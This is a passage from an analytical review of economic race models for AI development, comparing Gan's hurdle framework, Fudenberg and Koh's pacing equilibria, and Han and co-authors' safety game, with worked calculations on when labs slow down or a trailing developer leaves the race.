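Gan combines these effects into a single quantity, the value of a month, V. It is the amount by which cumulative hazard falls when a lab takes one more month to arrive. If H(x) is the cumulative hazard at research share x and T(x) is the arrival date, then

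V(x) = H′(x)/(−T′(x)).

The numerator is the hazard that a small increase in research adds, and the denominator is the time it saves. At full speed, one more percentage point of research brings arrival forward by 0.11 months.

A value of 1 percent a month means that an extra month lowers cumulative hazard by 0.01. At 50 percent research, V is 8.3 percent a month. The extra knowledge adds 10.8 percent and the extra exposure subtracts 2.6 percent, which gives V apart from a small rounding difference. If every lab took one more month, cumulative hazard would fall from 1.39 to about 1.30, and the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 73 percent.

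In the baseline, V is high for labs in a hurry and low for labs that are already moving slowly. Each lab can therefore keep slowing down until another month would no longer remove enough hazard to justify the wait. Gan calls the smallest V that justifies another month the lab's hurdle. A lab with a higher hurdle stops slowing down sooner and ends up moving faster.

### The contest over arrival dates

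What a lab gives up by waiting depends on the competition. Each of the N labs has its own systems and its own computing power. One of them wins a commercial prize worth Π, and every surviving lab also has a business worth B. A lab that arrives at date T wins the prize with probability

p = exp(−κT)/(the sum of exp(−κT) over all labs).

The contest sensitivity, κ, measures how much a head start helps. If κ = 0, the winner is random regardless of arrival dates, and as κ grows the first lab to arrive becomes almost certain to win. In the baseline, κ = 0.075 per month, so a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 2.5. A lab a year ahead of two level rivals wins 55 percent of the time, compared with one third when all three are level. A head start therefore matters much less than it would in a winner-take-all race.

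Each lab chooses its research share to maximise

exp(−the average of all labs' H) × exp(−rT) × (Πp + B).

The first factor is the probability that nobody causes a catastrophe, the second discounts a later reward, and the third is the expected reward.

In Gan's model, the survival factor includes each lab's hazard over its whole takeoff period, so after the first lab arrives, each remaining lab keeps adding danger until it arrives too. This differs from the two-clock model, in which the first completion switches off every accident clock.

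### Deriving the hurdle

Gan's derivation assumes three identical labs racing at the same speed, one of which considers arriving slightly earlier. It compares the downside and the benefit of each month saved.

1. **The cost in hazard.** The lab's own cumulative hazard rises by V. The industry's hazard is an average over N labs, so it rises by V/N, and the lab's expected payoff falls by that proportion.
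2. **The private gain.** Earlier arrival is worth r through discounting. It also raises the lab's chance of winning at the rate κp(1 − p), which is κ(N − 1)/N² when the labs are level. Multiplying this by the prize, Π, and dividing by the lab's expected reward, Π/N + B, gives a proportional gain of κ(N − 1)π/N. Here π = Π/(Π + NB) is the prize's share of the industry's total value.
3. **The balance.** In equilibrium the cost equals the gain, so V/N = r + κ(N − 1)π/N. Multiplying by N gives

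V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

The right-hand side is the racing hurdle. Gan sets r at 0.25 percent a month and π at one half, so the prize is worth three times B. Arriving a month earlier then adds about 1.7 percentage points to a lab's chance of winning. This is worth 2.5 percent of its expected reward, and discounting brings the total gain to 2.75 percent. Since the lab's own speed changes only a third of the industry's hazard, it waits only if V is at least three times 2.75 percent, or about 8.3 percent.

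The calculation is different under a common rule that sets the same research share for every lab. If all the labs arrive a month earlier, total hazard rises by the full V and no lab's chance of winning changes. The only gain is r, so the labs are jointly better off slowing down until V falls to 0.25 percent.

The racing hurdle of 8.3 percent a month therefore has three parts:

- 0.25 percent from discounting, r, which a common rule would count too
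- 0.50 percent from the hazard externality, (N − 1)r, because a lab ignores the damage its speed does to the other labs
- 7.5 percent from the contest, κ(N − 1)π, because a head start takes some of the prize from rivals.

A lab in the race requires 33 times as much hazard reduction to accept a month of delay as the industry would if it acted together.

### What the baseline gives

| Case | Research share | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
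|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, no contest (κ = 0) | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The common rule in the third row nearly stops capability research. The labs still arrive after 69 months because their computing power has grown more than a thousandfold by then. The rule serves only the labs' joint profit, so it leaves out what customers lose by waiting and the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else. It also has to bind every lab, because a lab that slows down alone achieves much less.

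The policy in the fourth row is less dramatic and perhaps closer to what a government might try. A one-year delay, spread over the whole takeoff period, lowers the risk from 75 to 47 percent, about two fifths of the reduction from the unlimited rule.

Safety effort is fixed at 5 percent of computing power in all four rows. When Gan raises it to 25 percent for every lab, the risk in the race falls from 75 to 54 percent, but the labs also increase their research share from 50 to 75 percent. More productive safety research has a similar effect. At 1.25 times the baseline productivity, the risk would fall to 63 percent if the labs kept their speed, but because they speed up, it falls only to 66 percent. Making each month safer lets labs go faster at the same risk, and the extra speed cancels part of the improvement.

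Developers in this model can also gain knowledge without slowing down. For a single lab, Gan's paper on allocating computing power finds that moving some of it from customers to safety research, mostly early on, lowers the risk from 75 to 51 percent without delaying any capability. Customers lose 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would otherwise have received during the takeoff period.

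### Why the order of removal matters

Removing the contest lowers the risk from 75 to 12 percent, and a common rule lowers it to 6 percent. The contest therefore appears to explain 63 points of the 69-point drop, or about 91 percent.

Gan also removes the two forces in the opposite order. If each lab counted the full hazard from its own research but still competed for the prize, its hurdle would be 2.75 percent. The labs would put 3.1 percent of their computing power into research, and the risk would be 33 percent. Then removing the contest lowers the risk to 6 percent, so in this order the contest accounts for only 39 percent of the gap. The contest's average share over the two orders is 65 percent.

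The two forces multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the hazard acts as if every private gain from speed, including the gain from the contest, were three times as large. The contest therefore adds 7.5 points to that lab's hurdle, compared with 2.5 points for a lab that counts all its hazard. The extra 5 points appear only when both forces are present, so they cannot be assigned to either one alone. It is safest to say that this race needs both forces, since either one alone supports research shares of at most a few percent.

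The balance also changes with the level of danger. Gan refits the model to a 25 percent probability of catastrophe at full speed, an estimate the forecasting group Samotsvety gave for misaligned AI taking over by 2100.

| | Full-speed risk of 75% | Full-speed risk of 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Risk under a common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Value of a month when racing | 8.3% | 1.7% |
| Research share without the contest | 0.33% | 5.2% |
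| Part of the gap that closes if the contest goes first | 91% | 69% |
| Part that closes if the contest goes after the hazard externality | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two orders | 65% | 44% |

In the milder case, the hazard externality explains more of the gap than the contest does, on average. A common rule still removes most of the risk, but the gap is 21 percentage points instead of 69. When the full-speed risk is below about 12 percent, discounting and the hazard externality alone would push labs past 50 percent research, so the contest is no longer needed to explain why they race at that share.

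### Which inputs are assumptions

Several of the main numbers come from a worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), which proposes ways to regulate American AI companies. These numbers are one group's judgments about a hypothetical future, and Gan presents the results as illustrations, not estimates.

| Input | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Takeoff period at full speed | 18 months | AI Futures Project |
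| Probability of catastrophe at full speed | 75% | AI Futures Project |
| Number of labs | 3 | AI Futures Project |
| Probability of catastrophe after a 12-month pause | 40% | AI Futures Project's figure for a government cap on risk, which Gan applies to a pause |
| Share of full-speed hazard that is state hazard | 50% | Assumption |
| Prize's share of industry value, π | 50% | Assumption |
| Research share of racing labs | 50% | Assumption |
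| Safety knowledge gained per month | 0.086 | Fitted to the 40% figure |
| Contest sensitivity, κ | 0.075 | Fitted to the 50% research share |

For the last row, Gan assumed that labs would race at 50 percent research and chose the κ that would produce that figure, rather than measuring how much a head start helps in the AI market. The contest's 7.5 percent is therefore what remains of the 8.3 percent after subtracting discounting and the hazard externality. If labs race that hard for some other reason, such as overconfidence about safety, this method would attribute the racing to the contest.

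The outcomes are sensitive to κ. With half the baseline value, labs put 8 percent of their computing power into research and the risk is 49 percent. With twice the baseline value, they put in 95 percent, the model's maximum, and the risk is 81 percent. If the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months at full speed, no value of κ makes 50 percent research an equilibrium.

Some conclusions depend less on the calibration than the exact numbers do. In every case Gan reports with a full-speed risk of 25 percent or more, removing the contest first closes more than two thirds of the gap between racing and a common rule. The formula for the hurdle doesn't depend on the calibration at all. It does assume that labs choose one research share and keep to it, whereas real labs can watch each other and change course.

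### Dividing the hazard by the number of labs

The payoff contains the average of the labs' cumulative hazards, not their sum. Each of three labs therefore contributes a third of H(x), and each of six would contribute a sixth. If all the labs move at the same speed, the industry's total hazard doesn't depend on how many labs there are.

Gan assumes a result like the neutrality that the two-clock model derives. In the two-clock model, an extra developer makes the first completion come sooner, which offsets the extra accidents. In Gan's model, the research shares fix the arrival dates, so adding a fourth lab at the same speed doesn't make any arrival earlier. Only the division by N prevents the fourth lab from adding to the danger.

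Gan divides by the number of labs, N, to isolate the effect of competition on incentives, and says that the result does not estimate how adding a lab would change physical risk. With this division, more labs make the race faster. As the number of labs increases from two to three to four, the hurdle rises from 5.0 to 8.3 to 10.6 percent, research from 11 to 50 to 95 percent, and risk from 53 to 75 to 81 percent. The risk rises entirely because the labs go faster.

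Gan also models the alternative in which each lab carries a fixed hazard equal to a third of H(x). A fourth lab then adds a third to the industry's total hazard at any given speed. If all four kept to 50 percent research, cumulative hazard would be 1.85 instead of 1.39, and the risk would be 84 percent instead of 75 percent.

Under this assumption, adding labs speeds up each lab less and can even slow it down. A lab's share of the danger it creates no longer shrinks as others enter, and its chance at the prize gets smaller. The hurdle is about 7.5 percent for two labs, 8.3 for three, 8.0 for four and 7.5 for five. Four labs would therefore each go slightly slower than three, but total risk still rises with every added lab in the cases Gan calculates, from one to five, because more labs are creating danger.

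A fixed hazard for each lab is the more natural assumption when labs train their own systems on their own computers. Similarly, opening a second pathogen laboratory does not halve the chance of a leak from the first. Dividing the hazard by N would fit better if the labs were splitting a fixed pool of dangerous work, but in Gan's model each new lab has its own full supply of computing power.

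## Risk from the leader alone, and risk borne by one developer alone

Several race models fall between the winner-only and every-contestant families. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, danger builds up during the race, as it does in Gan's model, but only the more advanced of the two firms creates it. In *To regulate or not*, by Han and three co-authors, every developer that skips precautions risks a disaster, but the disaster ruins only that developer.

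### When, whose and for whom

One can classify most race models by when the danger arises, whose work or system creates it, and who would suffer the harm.

The danger can arise at the end of the race, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model, or throughout the work, as in Gan's. It can also arise at each attempt to deploy. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), whose paper Fudenberg and Koh cite, study a race to implement a risky technology in which developers can learn more by waiting.

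Danger during the race may come from every developer or from the leader alone. Danger from finished systems may come from the winner or, as Polborn assumes, from whichever player shows the least restraint.

Most of these models assume that a catastrophe hurts everyone. Han's race game does not, and later versions of it differ on who can trigger the loss. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020), a disaster is more likely the more precautions the winning team skipped, and if one happens, the participants who took risks lose their winnings. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), both companies build up risk by working unsafely, but only the winner, or tied winners, can suffer a setback.

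| Model | When the danger arises | Whose work or system creates it | Who suffers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues; *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*; Roussel and colleagues | At the finish | The winner's | Everyone |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | At the finish | Probably the winner's | Everyone |
| Emery and colleagues, extended model | At the finish | The winner's, with some weight on the loser's | Everyone |
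| *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*; *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism* | At deployment | The leader's | Everyone |
| Polborn | When players complete their products | The least restrained player's | Everyone |
| Fudenberg, *Racing to Ruin* | While a firm is still developing | The leader's | Both firms |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | Whenever the leader is above the safety threshold, even during a pause | The leader's | Both firms |
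| Two-clock model | During the work, until someone finishes | Any developer's | Everyone |
| Gan | During each lab's work | Any lab's | Every lab |
| *To regulate or not* | During the race | Any careless developer's | That developer |
| Cimpeanu and colleagues | At the finish | The winning team's | Participants who took risks |
| *Humans Are More Diverse* | At the finish | The winner's | The winner |

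### A safety threshold that the leader can outrun

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds, so a firm at full speed gains one unit of capability per unit of time. A safety threshold rises at a constant rate g, between zero and one, which the firms cannot change. The threshold represents the state of alignment research or how well prepared institutions are.

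The hazard depends on D, how far the more advanced firm is above the threshold. At or below the threshold, there is no hazard. Above it, the hazard is positive and either stays level or rises with D. Because this is state hazard, a pause does not remove it at once. If g is 0.5, a leader 0.3 above the threshold must pause for 0.6 units of time to remove the hazard.

When risk comes from the leader alone, a firm that is strictly behind adds nothing to it. Suppose the hazard equals D, the leader's distance above the threshold. If the leader is 2.0 above the threshold and its rival is 1.9 above, the hazard is 2.0, the same as if the rival had built nothing. An every-contestant model that applied the same rule to each firm and added the results would give 3.9.

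The leader-only rule makes sense if the danger comes from entering unknown territory, because the second firm to get there discovers nothing worse than the first did. The rule is harder to defend when two companies each run their own system well above the threshold, since either system could fail even if the other does not.

Profits give both firms a reason to increase their capability. Before a disaster, a firm earns exp(α × its own capability − β × its rival's capability), with α larger than β. At α = 2 and β = 1, a firm's profit rises 22 percent if it gains 0.1 of capability and falls 10 percent if its rival does. If both gain 0.1, both earn about 11 percent more.

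### Racing and pacing

Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies. Under the racing strategy, a firm goes at full speed whatever happens. The pacing strategy depends on where the firms stand:

- A firm that is behind races until it catches up.
- A leader picks the best moment to stop pulling away. It then pauses, or moves along the threshold at speed g, while its rival catches up. If safety is too far behind, it races forever.
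- Firms that are level race up to the threshold and then advance along it together at speed g. If they start above it, they pause until safety catches up, unless the wait would be so long that racing pays better.

The actual hazard may change as a race goes on, so Fudenberg and Koh summarise it in one number, the effective hazard, λ. This is the constant hazard that would make a race starting from the threshold worth exactly as much to the firms as the real one. With discount rate r, and per unit of initial profit, two level firms on the threshold then get

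- 1/[r − g(α − β)] each from pacing together forever
- 1/[r − (α − β) + λ] each from racing together forever.

When both developers race, they add (1 − g)(α − β) to their profit growth but are exposed to λ. Both are therefore better off pacing together when λ is greater than (1 − g)(α − β).

If a leader is on the threshold and its rival will race regardless, slowing from full speed to g reduces the leader's own profit growth by (1 − g)α. The rival's speed is the same either way, so the leader's loss from β doesn't change. Slowing avoids λ, since nobody is above the threshold while the leader stays at g and still leads. Slowing alone is worthwhile only if λ is greater than (1 − g)α.

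These two cutoffs divide the possibilities into three regions. The equilibria are Markov perfect, meaning that each firm's choice depends only on current capabilities and the threshold, and neither firm could gain by changing its strategy from any position.

| Effective hazard | Is racing an equilibrium? | Is pacing an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Yes | No |
| Between the cutoffs | Yes | Yes |
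| Above (1 − g)α | No | Yes |

In the low region, either firm can abandon joint pacing and race. That firm then sets the frontier, so it faces the same danger as in a joint race and earns at least as much, however its rival responds.

In Fudenberg and Koh's example of the middle region, α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 1/2, and the effective hazard of 0.9 lies between the cutoffs of 0.5 and 1. Each firm gets 0.400 if both pace and 0.345 if both race, so both would rather pace together.

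Now suppose the leader is at the threshold with a capability of 0.20 and its rival is at 0.10. If the leader slows to half speed while the rival races, the rival catches up after 0.2 units of time. If the rival then keeps racing, the leader has given up its lead for a short period of safety. Slowing is then worth 0.3396 to the leader, compared with 0.3448 for racing immediately, so the leader races.

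But if the rival would settle into pacing after catching up, the same slowdown is worth about 0.370. The technology, the profits and the danger are the same in both cases. The leader's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do after catching up, and either expectation can be correct.

But a slowdown that the rival exploits lowers the leader's payoff by only 1.5 percent, while one that leads to joint pacing raises it by 7 percent. With these payoffs, a leader would do better to slow down if it believed there was more than about a 17 percent chance that its rival would pace once the two were level. In Fudenberg and Koh's equilibria, each firm knows the other's strategy, so this uncertainty doesn't arise.

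Faster safety progress, a higher hazard and more patient firms all favour pacing. If the hazard is a constant 0.9 above the threshold, raising g from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the upper cutoff from 1 to 0.8, and racing is no longer an equilibrium. The effect is weaker when the hazard grows in proportion to D, because faster safety progress then also makes racing less dangerous. Racing can then remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

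Firms can also keep each other pacing by threatening that if either stops, both will race forever. In the low and middle regions, as long as the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, this threat works exactly when pacing together is worth at least as much as racing together.

### Models that rivals cannot see

This kind of threat works best if each firm notices quickly when the other speeds up. AI companies use their newest models internally before releasing them, so a rival may see only older work. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag, L, between developing a capability and deploying it. Profits, danger and the rival's information all depend on deployed capability.

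A firm that secretly switches from pacing to full speed has L units of time before its rival can notice. By then it has built a lead of (1 − g)L, which it keeps even if the rival races from that moment on. Switching secretly is therefore more valuable when the lag L is longer.

With the numbers above and a constant hazard of 0.9, Fudenberg and Koh's formula for the value of a sprint reduces to 0.417 − 0.072 × exp(−2.4L). With no lag, a sprint is worth 0.345, well below the 0.400 from pacing. Its value rises to 0.382 at a lag of 0.3 and equals the value of pacing at a lag of about 0.61. At longer lags, joint pacing is no longer an equilibrium, although both firms still prefer it to a joint race.

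The lag matters only when the effective hazard is between the lower and upper cutoffs. Below the lower cutoff, the firms cannot sustain pacing at any lag. At or above the upper cutoff, they can sustain it at every lag, because a firm would pace even if its rival did not.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for instance to an outside evaluator, such as one from METR, working inside the company. Their case for transparency depends entirely on the hidden lead, because in their setup an internal model endangers nobody until its developer deploys it. If internal models were hazardous too, a firm that sprinted in secret would add danger before a rival could respond, but it would also face that danger sooner and so have less reason to sprint.

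### Danger that stops when development stops

*Racing to Ruin*, which Fudenberg and Koh released two months earlier, also ties the hazard to the leader. Each firm advances at a fixed speed until it stops for good, and the danger ends once both have stopped.

A firm stops when the hazard rate of a disaster that would end its profits exceeds the proportional rate at which further progress raises them. A more dangerous technology therefore makes for a shorter race. If firms see each other stop immediately, no equilibrium carries the technology past the point where a firm would stop even if its rival made no further progress. If they find out slowly enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops, and disaster is then certain.

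Fudenberg and Koh also sketch what would happen if the danger persisted after both firms had stopped. Stopping would then save a firm only from the *increase* in hazard. A firm would stop once the proportional gain in profit from further progress fell to

λ′/(r + λ),

where λ is now the current hazard and λ′ is how fast it rises with progress. Suppose r is 0.05 and λ′ is 0.02. At a hazard of 0.05, the firm stops when the gain falls to 20 percent per unit of progress. At a hazard of 0.15, it carries on until the gain falls to 10 percent. The more dangerous world has the longer race, because firms that expect to lose everything soon have less to protect. They call this a "nothing left to lose" effect. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the danger also outlasts development, but safety catches up with a leader that pauses, which gives it a safe future worth waiting for.

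A further variation would let a close runner-up add almost as much to the hazard as the leader does, which moves the model toward the case where every contestant adds to the danger. Fudenberg and Koh conjecture that, in this variation, a firm would make the race safer for its rival by stopping, and so might encourage the rival to race for longer.

### A setback for the careless developer only

The race game in *To regulate or not* has a different kind of danger. Two players race to complete W steps of progress and win a prize, B. In each round, a player works either safely, at a cost c, or unsafely, at no cost and s times as fast. The players also share a small market benefit, b, every round in proportion to their speeds, but an unsafe player may be found out and lose its share for that round.

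A player that always works unsafely has probability p<sub>r</sub> of a private setback, in which it loses everything it has gained. If it works unsafely half the time, the probability is half as large. A player that always works safely faces no such risk, whatever its opponent does.

When the prize is large and close, the small benefits and costs hardly matter. The payoffs per round are then as follows, in units of B/W, with the value for s = 1.5 and p<sub>r</sub> = 0.6 after each formula.

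| | Against a safe player | Against an unsafe player |
|---|---|---|
| Safe player gets | 1/2 = 0.5 | 0 |
| Unsafe player gets | (1 − p<sub>r</sub>)s = 0.6 | (1 − p<sub>r</sub>)s/2 = 0.3 |

At these values, working unsafely is better against either opponent, yet two unsafe players get 0.3 each where two safe ones would get 0.5. Han and his co-authors derive two thresholds from payoffs like these:

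- Two safe players do better than two unsafe ones when p<sub>r</sub> is above 1 − 1/s, or 33 percent at s = 1.5.
- Safe behaviour tends to spread when p<sub>r</sub> is above 1 − 1/(3s), or 78 percent at s = 1.5.

Above the second threshold, safe work has a higher expected payoff than unsafe work against an opponent equally likely to be safe or unsafe. In a population whose members copy more successful players, safe behaviour is then more likely to displace unsafe behaviour than to be displaced by it.

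When the risk is below 33 percent, the race is in what the paper calls an innovation zone, where recklessness benefits everyone and enforcing safety would do harm. Between 33 and 78 percent, the players would all gain from safety but drift away from it, and the paper recommends regulation. Above 78 percent, players choose safety without any rules. With five players instead of two, the upper threshold rises to 94 percent, because a larger group is more likely to contain someone who neglects safety and wins.

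It is reasonable to assume that the risk of many failures is private. A company that releases a faulty product may lose its customers to a careful competitor. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) defends this assumption for advanced AI too, arguing that many of the most severe risks may fall first on developers and their immediate users. Researchers have also run the game with human players, for example in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026).

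### What changes when everyone bears the loss

A setback that only the careless developer suffers gives it a reason to hold back, which a shared catastrophe may not. In the trap described in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a firm bears the same shared loss whether it leads or follows, so that loss doesn't affect its choice between the two.

In the earlier example of this trap, the leader expected −0.84 and the follower −1.46, so each firm wanted to lead, even at an expected loss. If the catastrophe had harmed only the leader, the follower would have expected +0.54. Both firms would then have preferred to follow, and neither would have deployed.

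The cancellation holds only if the chance of a shared catastrophe is the same whichever firm leads. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a leader lowers that chance by slowing down, so fear of the catastrophe can restrain the leader.

Han and his co-authors tested their results against shared harm in an extension where an unsafe player's setback also destroys a fraction, γ, of its safe opponent's payoff. They describe the results as robust, and when the prize is close, both thresholds stay exactly where they were. This is because, in the payoff table, a safe player facing an unsafe one has already lost the prize, so the setback can take almost nothing more from it.

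In long races, where the small benefits matter more than the distant prize, sharing the harm makes unsafe play more common. With b = 4, c = 1 and no chance of being found out, players who start safe and then copy their opponent's last move hold their own against unsafe players when p<sub>r</sub> is above 25 percent if setbacks are private, but only above 50 percent if they are fully shared. Shared harm also hurts the safe player, so the unsafe player is at less of a disadvantage. In the paper's analysis, this is a gain in welfare, because two unsafe players do better on average than two safe ones when p<sub>r</sub> is below 50 percent.

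When both players are careless, the extension still exposes each only to its own risk, p<sub>r</sub>, which is a serious omission in a model where every contestant creates danger. This would be right if neither could fail without the other. But if each could independently cause a disaster that ruined both, they would keep their winnings only with probability (1 − p<sub>r</sub>)².

With this one change, the p<sub>r</sub> above which safety is better for the pair falls from 33 to 18 percent at s = 1.5. At p<sub>r</sub> = 0.25, two safe players get 0.5 each, while two unsafe players get 0.56 each under the private rule and 0.42 under the shared rule. In the original game, this race falls in the innovation zone, where regulation does harm. Under the shared rule it needs regulation, because unsafe play still spreads until p<sub>r</sub> reaches about 71 percent.

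Even with this correction, welfare in the race game is the average payoff of the developers, so advice to encourage risk-taking assumes that a disaster harms no one else. That assumption may be acceptable for a failed product, but not for an escaped virus or an AI system that nobody can control.

Who needs supervision also depends on who bears the risk. Cimpeanu and colleagues study networks where a few players have many more connections than the rest. They find that when the prize is close, making a small number of the best-connected players permanently safe can pull most of the others toward safety. The players who remain unsafe are mainly a danger to themselves if setbacks are private. But if any of them could cause a shared catastrophe, a policy that reached nearly everyone could still leave most of the danger in place, depending on how reckless the last few were.

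## What a trailing developer has reason to do

A trailing developer will probably lose, so it has to decide whether to stay in the race. If it leaves, it gives up a small chance of winning and stops adding whatever danger its own work creates.

The two-developer example is enough to work out this choice, though the calculation below is not a published theorem. It assumes that effort doesn't reduce a developer's payoff, that a late reward is worth as much as an early one, and that the leader works in the same way whether or not it has a rival. As in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a developer gets 1 if it succeeds safely, 1 − e if its rival does, and 0 if there is a catastrophe. A developer that leaves the race can no longer win or cause an accident, but it still gets 0 if the leader causes a catastrophe.

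### If only the winner's system is dangerous

Subscript 1 denotes the leader and subscript 2 the trailing developer. If the trailing developer leaves, the leader eventually finishes, and the trailing developer's expected payoff is (1 − e)(1 − p<sub>1</sub>).

If it stays, it finishes first with probability a<sub>2</sub>/(a<sub>1</sub> + a<sub>2</sub>) and then expects 1 − p<sub>2</sub>. In all other cases the leader wins, and the trailing developer expects exactly what it would have had by leaving. Staying therefore matters only in the races it would win, and it should stay if

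1 − p<sub>2</sub> > (1 − e)(1 − p<sub>1</sub>).

The condition under which a developer gains by staying in the race does not depend on the completion rates. It is the same for a developer with a one in seven chance of winning as for one with a one in sixty chance, because the size of the chance affects only how much they gain.

In the example, p<sub>1</sub> is 10 percent and p<sub>2</sub> is 20 percent. At e = 0.3, the trailing developer stays because 0.80 is greater than 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. It would leave only if e were below about 0.11, meaning that it hardly minded losing.

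### If every developer's work is dangerous

Now set both deployment failure probabilities to zero and use the accident rates instead. The trailing developer expects

- (1 − e)a<sub>1</sub>/(a<sub>1</sub> + h<sub>1</sub>) if it leaves
- [a<sub>2</sub> + (1 − e)a<sub>1</sub>]/(a<sub>1</sub> + a<sub>2</sub> + h<sub>1</sub> + h<sub>2</sub>) if it stays.

Staying is better when the second expression is larger. Multiplying out and cancelling the terms that appear on both sides leaves

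ea<sub>1</sub>a<sub>2</sub> + a<sub>2</sub>h<sub>1</sub> > (1 − e)a<sub>1</sub>h<sub>2</sub>,

and dividing by a<sub>1</sub>a<sub>2</sub>(1 − e) gives the condition for staying:

h<sub>2</sub>/a<sub>2</sub> < (e + h<sub>1</sub>/a<sub>1</sub>)/(1 − e).

The trailing developer's accident ratio, on the left side, is 0.4, and the leader's, on the right, is 0.033. At e = 0.3 the threshold is 0.333/0.7 = 0.476, which is above 0.4, so the trailing developer stays. At e = 0.2 the threshold is 0.233/0.8 = 0.292, which is below 0.4, so it leaves. The decision changes at e = 0.26.

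Suppose the trailing developer's completion rate drops from 0.05 to 0.005 while its accident rate stays at 0.02. Its accident ratio is now 4, and it would stay only if e were above 0.79, so it leaves at e = 0.3.

| Case | Winner-only: stay / leave | Every-contestant: stay / leave |
|---|---|---|
| e = 0.3, a<sub>2</sub> = 0.05 | **0.654** / 0.630 | **0.684** / 0.677 |
| e = 0.2, a<sub>2</sub> = 0.05 | **0.731** / 0.720 | 0.763 / **0.774** |
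| e = 0.3, a<sub>2</sub> = 0.005 | **0.633** / 0.630 | 0.642 / **0.677** |

The table gives the trailing developer's expected payoffs, with the better choice in bold.

In both families of models, staying in the race makes a difference only if something happens at the trailing developer before the leader's race is over. In a winner-only model, the trailing developer can only finish, while in an every-contestant model it may have an accident instead. At the original rates, 71 percent of these first events are completions. At the lower completion rate, only 20 percent are, so when the trailing developer's continued work makes a difference, it is usually by causing a catastrophe.

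Without enmity (e = 0), a trailing developer has reason to stay in the race only if its accident ratio is lower than the leader's. Enmity makes it willing to stay with a higher ratio than the leader's, even if its presence makes the race more dangerous.

A finished system can also fail, and the two dangers together can change a decision that neither would change alone. With all six numbers from the example and e = 0.3, the trailing developer expects 0.603 if it stays and 0.610 if it leaves. It should therefore leave, although it should stay under either family of models alone.

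### Why it is behind

In an every-contestant model, whether it matters how far behind a developer is depends on why it is behind. A laboratory with a tenth of the staff and equipment may make a tenth of the progress and have a tenth of the accidents. It then has the same accident ratio as a full-sized laboratory, so its small size gives it no reason to leave the race. The ratio rises if a laboratory does the same amount of dangerous work but has chosen a poor approach or has much further to go.

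If only the most advanced work is dangerous, a developer that is far behind has an accident rate close to zero and can carry on while adding almost nothing to the danger. This is why the follower in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where development also has no direct cost, can race to catch up even under the pacing strategy.

### How careful to be

A developer that stays can still choose to work more carefully. Precautions usually cost some speed, so the useful measure is how much accident rate a precaution has to remove for each unit of completion rate it costs. If S is the developer's expected payoff from the race, the precaution is worthwhile when that ratio exceeds

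(1 − S)/S.

In the every-contestant example at e = 0.3, S is 0.88 for the leader and 0.68 for the trailing developer, so the cutoffs are 0.13 and 0.46. A precaution that lowers the completion rate by 0.01 has to lower the accident rate by 0.0013 to be worthwhile for the leader, and by 0.0046 to be worthwhile for the trailing developer. The trailing developer needs a reduction about three and a half times as large because it has less to lose.

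The winner-only model leads to the same conclusion. A 10 percent slowdown is worthwhile for the leader if it lowers the probability of deployment failure by about 0.5 percentage points, but the trailing developer needs a reduction of about 1.6 points.

### When effort costs something

Research is expensive, and a developer that will probably lose is probably wasting its money. Suppose the trailing developer pays k a year for as long as the race lasts, measured as a fraction of the value of winning safely. In the winner-only model it then stays if

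a<sub>2</sub> × [(1 − p<sub>2</sub>) − (1 − e)(1 − p<sub>1</sub>)] > k.

How much a trailing developer will pay to stay in the race depends on its completion rate. At e = 0.3, it will pay up to 0.85 percent of the prize a year when its completion rate is 0.05, but only 0.085 percent when the rate is 0.005. At the lower rate, any noticeable cost would drive it out. So the claim that distance doesn't matter in a winner-only model holds only when effort is free, or nearly so. Models of patent races, where research costs money and there is no risk of disaster, have long included laggards that give up.

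In the every-contestant model, the same developer will spend at most 0.26 percent of the prize a year to stay in the race, because the danger it creates offsets most of what it gains from a chance of winning. If staying took 0.5 percent a year, it would remain in the winner-only race but leave the every-contestant one.

Impatience, by contrast, favors staying in the race. If the trailing developer discounts the future at 5 percent a year, it places less value on a safe success by the leader, which takes more than three years on average. At e = 0.2, this is just enough to keep it in the every-contestant race, which it would leave without discounting. This result assumes that the years before the technology arrives have no value of their own. If they do, an early catastrophe destroys more, and the case for leaving is stronger.

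### When the leader reacts

A leader with a rival close behind may cut corners. In the winner-only example at e = 0.3, the trailing developer should still stay in the race unless its presence raises the probability that the leader's deployment fails from 10 percent to above 14 percent. If the trailing developer's completion rate were 0.005, a rise to 10.4 percent would be enough to make it leave, though a leader would have little reason to react to a rival so far behind.

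In the every-contestant example, the limit is a rise in the leader's accident rate from 1.0 to about 1.4 percent a year. If the leader worked faster, and its accidents and progress rose in the same proportion, the trailing developer's choice would not change.

Armstrong and colleagues include this reaction in their case where capabilities are public. The leader chooses s = Δ/e, where Δ is the second team's gap in capability. This is the safety level at which the winner-only condition just fails, with 1 − p<sub>1</sub> = s and 1 − p<sub>2</sub> = s − Δ.

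This also shows a second way distance can matter in a winner-only model. If a trailing team can win only by being reckless, its finished system will be worse the further behind the team is. The simple condition treats p<sub>2</sub> as fixed, which is reasonable for a developer that is merely slow.

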